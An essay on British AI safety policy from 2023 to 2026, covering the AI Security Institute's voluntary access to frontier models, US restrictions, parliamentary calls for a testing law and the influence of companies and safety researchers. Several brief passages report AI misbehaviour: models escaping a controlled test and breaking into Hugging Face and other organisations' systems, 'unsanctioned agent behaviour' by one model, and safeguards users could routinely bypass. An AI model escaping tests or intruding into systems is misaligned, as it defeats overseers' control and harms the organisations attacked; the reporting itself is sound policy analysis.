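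The British government was no more forthcoming. In January 2026 it was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before deployment, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it could test, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Twenty months after the Commons committee had asked for names, ministers were still protecting companies from embarrassment, the only real penalty for refusing access.

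AISI's technical standing nevertheless rose. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The most recent published test shows how good AISI's access can be when a company cooperates. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI had let AISI test the model without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, which an ordinary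 customer could not have done. The results therefore better reflect what the model could do for an attacker who got past those guardrails.

AISI published these findings at the start of December, two weeks after the model's release. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI therefore met the most demanding reading of the 2023 pledge, but it also decided for itself whether those safeguards were good enough.

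### The US government as gatekeeper

Until 2026, the companies decided whether AISI saw a model, but that summer the US government showed that it could decide instead. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everybody. The University of Surrey noted that users in allied countries had no access until the controls ended on 1 July.

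Then on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although it had also been left out for Claude 3. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, was more diplomatic in a letter to a Commons committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, days after Anthropic's launch.

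Three weeks later, the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold their next models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a senior US official who told POLITICO that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, so the policy can't have been applied very consistently.

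British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that he had spent weeks working with the US government and the companies to "retain access", including in talks at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described the result as a reversal by Washington and a win for Burnham.

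If so, Britain used diplomacy to regain access it had no right to demand. Narayan seemed aware of this. He said a country that depends on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The access still depends on voluntary agreements with the companies, and now also seems to need American consent.

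### Who held the bargaining power, and what the companies gained

The companies could refuse, and did so over the weights in 2023, Claude 3 in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. None appears to have suffered much beyond some bad publicity. The autumn of 2026 was different because the White House was involved, and it isn't clear how far OpenAI and Anthropic would have wanted to withhold their models without its involvement.

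AISI needed the companies' goodwill to do its job. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Ministers also had an economic reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which could expand in Britain or take their business elsewhere. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that AISI could not block a release or attach conditions to one. It compared AISI's testing to testing a new drug against standards set by the drug company, with no regulator able to refuse approval. Over the next two years, the testing improved a great deal, but AISI's powers did not change. In a July 2026 report, the Institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that it still depended on voluntary cooperation and had no link to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory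 enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The government did, however, offer companies that cooperated expert help at public expense. AISI's staff, who include people from the intelligence agencies and from the AI companies themselves, have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They pass the results to the developer, who tries to fix the problem and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," said Davies, one of AISI's computer scientists. Some of this help comes from people who know things about weapons and spying that the developer's own staff may not.

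Companies also gain credibility from AISI's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the tests in the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and when parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust, the company pointed to AISI. This can reassure the public more than the tests justify, since AISI looks for dangers and cannot certify that a model is safe. But AISI also publishes unflattering findings. It and its American counterpart tested a version of Claude and found that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards. In 2026, AISI published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

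The companies may also have gained an argument against regulation. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (September 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building cosier relationships with the testing bodies, and saw a wider attempt to keep strict rules out of Britain and the United States. That is a journalist's reading of their motives, and a company could welcome outside testing because it was worried about its own models. Whatever its motives, though, a company that dislikes the idea of a law has an incentive to give AISI access often enough to make one look unnecessary, because ministers find it harder to justify forcing companies to do something they already do most of the time.

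## Who wanted voluntary testing, who wanted a law, and who prevailed?

In 2023, British law did not require companies to let the state test their frontier models, and as of December 2026 it still does not. This has suited the companies, but there is less evidence than one might expect that they asked for it. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were telling Parliament that some rules should be mandatory, and ministers still had not introduced a bill.

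### What the companies said they wanted in 2023

A company that calls for regulation may mean broad principles, licences for the largest models, or a British law requiring it to submit its next model to AISI. It can support one of these without supporting the others.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. On 24 May, the day he met Sunak, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, an EU law then under negotiation. He dropped the threat within days. Supporting a licensing agency that nobody had designed yet committed OpenAI to nothing, whereas the AI Act was a draft law with specific duties.

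A House of Lords inquiry into large language models asked whether Britain needed further regulation or whether this would stifle innovation. In written evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI replied that it was "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety" while keeping the technology's benefits available. It wanted governments to support testing by independent experts before release, and better science for measuring dangerous capabilities so that policymakers could decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations". It praised AISI and listed the voluntary commitments it had made that July alongside other laboratories, but it did not ask Parliament to make testing mandatory.

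The word "obligations" suggests that OpenAI expected binding rules at some point and was not arguing against a law. But the company wanted the science to come first, which in practice meant delaying a law.

The 2023 evidence on Google DeepMind and Anthropic is weaker because much of it comes from ministers. In February 2024 the government told the Commons in a written statement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2024) that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported its approach, as had "leading AI safety experts". In its full response to the white paper consultation, the government also claimed the support of start-ups and "many leading voices in academia and civil society". The approach included five principles, a new testing body and the possibility of a legal duty on regulators later. A company could have endorsed all of that and still accepted a law on testing.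 It is therefore an inference, mostly from their commercial interests, that these two companies preferred voluntary testing.

The inference is safer for Meta, which had said in 2024 that it should only have to deal with American rules. In February 2026 Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft called it "a sensible start". Both wanted countries to bring their standards closer together, and Sherman pointed out that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. That is a legitimate reason to dislike a separate British testing law, but it is also convenient, because a common international standard could take many years to agree.

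### What the safety advocates asked for

Some safety advocates wanted much more than testing. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause and, if the laboratories refused, a government-imposed moratorium. Pause AI also wanted governments to intervene.

The think tanks that regularly dealt with officials were milder. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) told the government that the white paper showed "real promise" and could balance innovation with reducing risk. It particularly liked the commitment to accountability from an AI system's design to its use. It also pointed out that concern about "societal-scale risks" had grown since March.

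Licensing had support from people on both sides. In July 2023, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and CLTR joined employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in writing *Frontier AI Regulation*, with Markus Anderljung as lead author. The paper argued that self-regulation would not be enough and that governments should ensure safety standards existed, require developers to report what they were building, and have some way to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the most capable models. This went further than what OpenAI proposed to the Lords five months later. A paper by individual employees doesn't commit their employer, but people inside the companies were arguing for binding rules as early as some of the nonprofits were.

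Other organisations thought Sunak might be moving towards a law. Carnegie UK, a foundation that had worked on Britain's online safety bill, said in its consultation response that events had overtaken the white paper, citing the prime minister's "markedly more cautious" statements about regulation.

But Parliament was not yet pushing hard in that direction. The Lords committee that had taken OpenAI's evidence reported in February 2024 that the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted ministers to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and near-term risks. Advocates of a law on extreme risks could not count on much support from these peers.

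Some of them may have accepted a voluntary start for practical reasons. Sunak was offering a well-funded public body that could begin work at once, and a bill would have taken many months and might not have passed.

### Sunak's case for waiting

In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He believed in innovation as a matter of principle and doubted that Parliament could write sensible laws about something it did not yet fully understand. The government would first build its own ability to examine the models.

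Sunak's argument that officials did not understand AI well enough to legislate was a good one in 2023, when very few of them had examined a frontier model and the tests were crude. A law that required a particular test might have been out of date before it came into force. This is a reason not to fix tests, or limits on what a model may do, in law, but it is a much weaker argument against a legal right of access, because officials needed access to gain that understanding.

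His government went further in its February 2024 response to the consultation. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI once people understood the risks better, and described binding duties that might fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers would consider a law if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

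Two months later, POLITICO reported gaps in AISI's access that look like the kind of failure ministers had said might justify a law. The Conservatives lost office in July 2024, so we cannot know whether they would have acted on them.

Sunak seems to have become more opposed to a law. In 2023 he argued only against regulating too soon. In 2025, the year he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, he said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate".

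### Labour's promised bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted this line in urging the party to keep its word. The new government's first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out ministers' plans for legislation, was vaguer, saying they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* listed the deadlines ministers had since missed, and the table adds earlier and later events.

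| Date | What Labour promised or planned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models | A vaguer line in the King's Speech |
| End of 2024 | A draft bill | Nothing appeared |
| June 2025 | A "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament | No bill by December 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | A public consultation | Nothing by March 2026 |

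Labour first planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit models like those behind ChatGPT to AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. This was the closest Britain came to compulsory testing. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, postponed the bill in favour of a broader one. Mediafax attributed the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment in AI.

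Kyle also wanted the bigger bill to cover copyright. Musicians including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were attacking the government over a plan to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Including copyright tied a fairly technical duty on a handful of companies to one of the government's most bitter disputes, which must have made the duty harder to pass.

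Public opinion was not the obstacle to a law. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of British people thought the government should be able to stop the use of AI products that posed serious risks. Most also thought the state should be responsible for AI safety, rather than private companies alone.

By 2026 ministers were defending the existing arrangement on its merits. Asked in the Commons on 20 May whether Britain would introduce enforceable standards, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered that regulations already applied to AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief, and that a new Crime and Policing Act allowed ministers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. He also mentioned AISI's work. This was essentially the white paper's argument, and it does not address the danger that a model could be harmful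 before any customer uses it.

Two weeks later a member of the House of Lords complained that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also rejected the idea that Britain had to choose between regulation and innovation.

### Parliament's demands for a law in 2026

ControlAI, a nonprofit in London, has run the most visible campaign for binding rules. It warns above all about superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at almost everything and that nobody may be able to control. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The LabourList article, published that month, went further and called for an international ban on developing superintelligence and a British law that made pursuing it illegal, with AISI as the regulator.

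Events in the summer of 2026 helped the campaigners. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or whether ministers were considering new legal requirements.

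In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by evading or disabling the authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone might use to build one. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that more than 70 MPs and peers supported a ban.

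Sobel's bill had little chance of becoming law. MPs who are not ministers often introduce bills to draw attention to an issue, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted before the bill's planned second reading on 13 November that it did not have the government's support. Even if passed, the bill would not necessarily have given AISI a right to test current models, although the power to monitor precursors might have come close.

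Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a different AI bill on 14 September. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee objected that AISI had no statutory power and that regulators could neither test systems before release nor block those that were unacceptably risky. It wanted stricter duties for higher-risk systems, a ban on some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and a single oversight body that could impose sanctions. Rights groups had been asking for many of these measures since 2023. They had often competed with safety advocates for ministers' attention, but both could now support a law covering the whole industry.

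The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) made the most detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. The committee credited AISI with "invaluable work" but said that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action if AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models.

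The House of Commons select committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules, with powers to pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a running service.

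The LabourList article proposed making AISI itself the regulator. The committee's plan is probably better for AISI's research, because companies may tell its staff less if those staff can also ban their products. But the committee's plan would require the government to build a second expert organisation in a field where qualified people are scarce and expensive.

### How the companies' positions had changed

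The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta together on 13 October, before it reported. In its invitation, the committee had asked whether safety testing before release should be "legally mandatory".

The four companies gave different answers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Liam Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that rules for companies should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more cautious, supporting a legal framework and an international convention but thinking that only some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting. He said relying entirely on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models.

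Owen Larter of Google DeepMind did not endorse a mandatory framework when MPs asked him about one, and said the company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman, speaking for Meta, welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular sectors as a starting point.

Google DeepMind gave this answer even though it had been the most cooperative company in early 2024. A company may be willing to provide access on its own terms but less willing to accept a law that lets someone else set them. Anthropic, which had been less forthcoming with Claude 3, now wanted binding rules.

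Even OpenAI's and Anthropic's new positions left much undecided. A duty to report incidents would require OpenAI to tell the state about them, but it would not let AISI see a model beforehand or let anyone stop its release. Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was more detailed. Its principles for AI legislation included risk assessments, testing, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. These were much closer to what the committee wanted, although they were principles for AI legislation generally, not a draft of a British law.

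The companies had several possible reasons for changing their position. Their executives may have become more worried after the companies' own models broke into other organisations' systems that summer. A law would bind their competitors, so a company that wanted to spend more time on safety would run less risk of losing customers to one that did not. A company with OpenAI's revenue might also find it easier to comply than a small rival would. The executives' statements to the committee cannot establish which reason mattered most.

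Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns as evidence that the company was not "racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision does count in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI made it alone, judging its own product, and could have decided otherwise.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the same hearing that his staff do not certify, approve or reject models. MPs asked Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she said it was for the moment.

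### The Burnham government's answer

Just before the hearing, ministers had seemed unwilling to legislate. At Labour's conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, as saying that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains a model on their work without a licence, but this is not the same as a ban.

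Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to models that companies train in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies whose models British customers use every day, and copyright law gives AISI no right to test those models.

Andy Burnham sounded more worried. Before appearing at a parliamentary committee on 30 November, he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI became more capable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He told MPs that people must always remain in control of AI. He also wanted developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how developers managed risk, two of the business committee's requests.

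He proposed to achieve this through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign in November 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. It announced no bill on frontier AI, but it promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for data centres and for essential services such as energy and health. That bill could help a hospital survive an attack that uses AI, but it would not require AI developers to let AISI test their models.

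Burnham may still change his mind. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the Financial Times thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, and that he has now promised to take personal charge of the country's defence against its risks. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so he should have to respond to the proposed bill early in 2027. But his government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency, and an international agreement gives ministers another reason to wait.

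### Did the companies keep testing voluntary?

The Conservatives already preferred to regulate AI without a new law when the companies visited No 10 in May 2023, so the visit cannot explain why Britain had none. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Boris Johnson's government proposed principles for AI that existing regulators would apply without new legislation. Sunak's government kept that plan in the white paper. The party had reached this view before frontier models became a major concern for it, and the view suited its wider attitude to regulating business.

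Sunak and the companies made testing voluntary only later, in May and June 2023, when he accepted a promise of access without a law requiring it. The March white paper could not have settled the question, because Britain had no programme for testing frontier models then. Sunak might have accepted a voluntary arrangement even if the companies would have welcomed a law, because he wanted to show results at a summit that autumn and Parliament could not have passed a serious bill in time.

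It is more plausible that the companies helped keep the arrangement in place, which they could do without lobbying against a bill. Ministers cited the companies' support in February 2024 when defending their decision not to legislate. Over the next two years, the companies gave AISI enough access for ministers to argue that the system was working.

Ministers had another reason to be careful with a law. The business committee noted that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. If Britain required testing before a company sold a model there, the company could keep the model out of the country. Ministers also valued the access to models they already had. Cavanaugh and Singer (*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, 2026) wrote that AISI had been the only body outside the United States with early access to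 Anthropic's Mythos models earlier that year, and described such access as useful for national security and growth. A minister who believed this might avoid confronting AI companies even if none of them asked him to.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed position and said they wanted mandatory rules. If the companies' opposition had been the main obstacle, this should have made a bill easier, but by early December there was still no sign of one. This is only weak evidence that something else was holding ministers back, because less than two months had passed since the hearing and Google DeepMind and Meta had not joined the call for mandatory rules.

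The 2025 delay is a better case for examining company influence, because the government then had a real plan for a testing law. It reportedly shelved the law because of relations with Trump and fear of losing investment. The companies could have encouraged those concerns, but ministers could also have reached them by themselves. Kyle held monthly meetings with Anthropic shortly before he postponed the bill, and they may or may not have discussed it. A record of what Anthropic said about compulsory testing in those meetings would be far more useful than another general statement in favour of regulation.

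## How did independent researchers and nonprofits reach the government?

AI safety researchers and nonprofits had few private meetings with ministers in 2023, but they reached the government by publishing warnings that Sunak responded to, taking a paper on regulation to his advisers, and going to work for the Taskforce. Most of them arrived after Sunak had begun to describe the Taskforce as a safety project, so they probably did more to shape how the government carried out its new policy than to bring the policy about, although one researcher joined early enough to have done both.

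### Three public warnings

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the first warning in late March 2023, around the same time as the white paper. The warning was an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The environmental writer McKibben noted in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* that dozens of AI professors and futurist thinkers had signed it, including the historian Yuval Harari.

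Sunak did not take up the idea of a pause. The letter also called for public funding of technical safety research, and less than three months later he promised £100 million for it. This is weak evidence that the letter influenced him, because many people who thought a pause was unworkable also wanted more safety research.

The second warning was Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", which the Financial Times published in mid-April. He argued that companies were competing to build something that could escape human control and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted the companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

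Hogarth was an unusual person to argue this, since he had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He said in TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) that spending time with the people who ran them had shown him where the technology was heading, and that it made him "quite uncomfortable". A Conservative minister might well have taken this more seriously from an investor than from a campaigner. POLITICO reported in September that followers of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, credited the essay with bringing their concerns about AI to a mainstream audience. But it did not change policy at once, and ministers gave the Taskforce its largely economic brief less than two weeks after the essay appeared.

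The third warning was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

The May statement left out any demand for a pause, which made it much easier for the companies to support. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023), Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the May statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Microsoft executives as signatories, but noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

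To attract those signatures, the statement had to leave out specific policies. A minister who took it seriously could have responded with a licensing law, a treaty, a research programme or a conference. Sunak chose a conference and a research programme, which the companies could accept more easily than a licensing law. The statement may have helped put the risk of extinction on his agenda, but it cannot explain why he chose those responses.

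Sunak responded to the statement in public. POLITICO quoted him as saying he was "looking very carefully" at this kind of risk, and on 12 June he told London Tech Week that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers, including the most extreme ones. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit on 7 June, soon after the statement came out.

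The statement gave Sunak a public reason to act, but he may already have decided to. If TIME was right that on 24 May he invited the company chiefs to a summit, he was planning one before the statement appeared.

### The July paper on frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which researchers from CLTR and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote with company employees in July, was much more specific, covering only foundation models with abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It gave three reasons these models would be hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer may be unable to prevent misuse after release, and copies of a model can spread quickly.

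They therefore wanted developers to assess the risks of a model before release and let outsiders examine it. Developers would use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, then keep watching for new dangers.

CLTR presented the paper at No 10, according to a CLTR memo that POLITICO obtained. Sunak's special advisers on AI attended, along with a director and a deputy director from DSIT. A meeting like this would not appear in Sunak's published list of meetings.

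The paper came too late to explain the turn towards safety, because Sunak was already talking about "frontier labs" on 12 June. Officials may have seen a draft or heard the ideas from the researchers before then, but there is no public evidence of it.

The paper could more easily have influenced the decisions that ministers made over the summer. In September they added "Frontier" to the Taskforce's name and said the summit would focus on frontier AI, which was close to the paper's account of which models mattered most. But they did not adopt licensing, the paper's most controversial suggestion, or require developers to follow any of its other proposals. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had also helped write the paper, so the think tanks could not claim all the credit even for the parts that resembled government policy.

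### Researchers who joined the government

One safety researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was working in DSIT before the policy changed. Donelan recruited him in April 2023, and he paused his PhD to take the job. His supervisor was David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who worked on alignment. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. He credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety.

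Hogarth was praising a colleague and did not say which efforts he meant. Still, Rajkumar started the month ministers announced a largely economic Taskforce, and he was there when Sunak began to present it as a safety project. He is the most plausible example of a safety researcher influencing the decision from inside the department. If he did influence it, he did so as a civil servant whom a minister had hired, which is different from a nonprofit persuading the government from outside.

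Matt Clifford, who was advising on the Taskforce, told an EA conference in London in June that anyone who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government or taking a secondment there, because there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He said most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that were familiar to his audience. He also warned that hyping apocalyptic risks did not usually work with policymakers.

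People in the effective altruism (EA) movement were keen to accept the invitation from the prime minister's adviser. Someone shared the Taskforce's recruitment advertisement on the EA Forum, and an AI safety researcher told POLITICO anonymously that EAs were "scrambling" to be part of the Taskforce and the summit. Because they had been invited, it would be a little misleading to call this lobbying. The government was short of experts, and many of those it needed worked for the companies it wanted to examine.

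Hogarth told TIME that researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service and would take a real pay cut for it. He worked unpaid himself. By 7 September, his team included people with experience at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as at three organisations that researched AI safety: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The Taskforce announced its best-known outside experts that day. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) after working at OpenAI, joined the advisory board. Yarin Gal of Oxford University became research director, and Krueger would help plan the research programme before the summit. These roles differed greatly in influence, since a research director can decide what a team works on, while a board member may only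 give an opinion a few times a year.

According to CLTR's August memo, its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was also in the process of joining DSIT on secondment and was already advising several policy teams informally. The secondment was for only one day a week, but it would run until the summit, while officials were preparing the event.

People had started moving between the nonprofits and the government earlier. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy and the July paper's lead author, had been a specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office. An official who supported the Taskforce also helped run an introductory AI safety course for policy professionals, which a group with EA funding organised.

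Some researchers thought these arrangements were a mistake. Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER, told POLITICO that some people had been trying to move staff straight from existential risk organisations into government policy jobs. He had expressed reservations about secondments because he thought researchers so closely connected to the bodies they wanted to regulate could not be trusted to be fair or objective. Whittlestone replied that she was worried about companies dominating the discussion and had argued for more independent experts at the summit.

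The Citizens, a campaigning nonprofit, made a harsher criticism in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). It argued that EA supporters and people with private interests might lead the Taskforce to neglect public safety, and noted that EA bodies had given Krueger about $2.3 million. It was unsurprising that funders concerned about extreme risk supported someone who studied it, and the funding did not establish that he had changed any decision. But The Citizens also asked a fair question about how DSIT's conflict-of-interest rules would work in practice for Taskforce members, and DSIT did not respond.

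### The Taskforce's outside partners

The Taskforce announced partnerships with four organisations in September. It did not say what the partnerships were worth, so it is unclear how many were paid contracts.

| Partner | What it was | What it would do for the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | A project of ARC that tested models for catastrophic risks | Assess risks just beyond the current frontier before the summit |
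| Center for AI Safety | The nonprofit behind the May statement | Help the Taskforce work with the wider scientific community |
| Collective Intelligence Project | A nonprofit that developed new ways to govern technology | Send its two founders on secondment to design tests of social effects |
| Trail of Bits | A cybersecurity research and consulting firm | Study where cybersecurity and frontier AI risks meet |

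POLITICO found that EA donors had funded every partner except Trail of Bits. The Center for AI Safety's funding included $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work. But the partners did not all have the same concerns. The Collective Intelligence Project's role was to study effects on society, which were closer to the concerns of rights and ethics groups.

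ARC Evals probably had the most to offer. It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether unreleased models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Taskforce had eight weeks left before the summit and needed people who knew how to run such tests. A nonprofit in that position can influence policy without persuading ministers, because officials may adopt its methods and, with them, its view of which dangers are worth measuring. AISI later tested models' ability to act autonomously, though it could also have learned to do this from the companies.

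### Did Hogarth turn the Taskforce towards safety?

POLITICO reported that ministers had originally intended the Taskforce to build "sovereign" AI capability, and that Hogarth's arrival brought a new emphasis on safety. The documents from April and June, however, show that the change began before his appointment was public. Two months before taking charge of the £100 million public programme, Hogarth had called for the AI race to slow down. If he caused the change, it would be the strongest case of an advocate influencing the policy.

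| Date in 2023 | Stated purpose of the Taskforce | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | British capability and wide adoption of safe, reliable models | No chair; Clifford advising |
| 12 June | AI safety research | No chair announced |
| 18 June | Safety research as "a key focus" before the summit, along with British capability | Hogarth announced as chair |
| 7 September | Evaluating risks from frontier AI | Hogarth, after about 11 weeks |

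In the UK government's April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers said the Taskforce would act as "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan said safe and reliable systems were "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". But they also wanted the first pilots in public services within six months, and the announcement did not mention extinction or loss of control.

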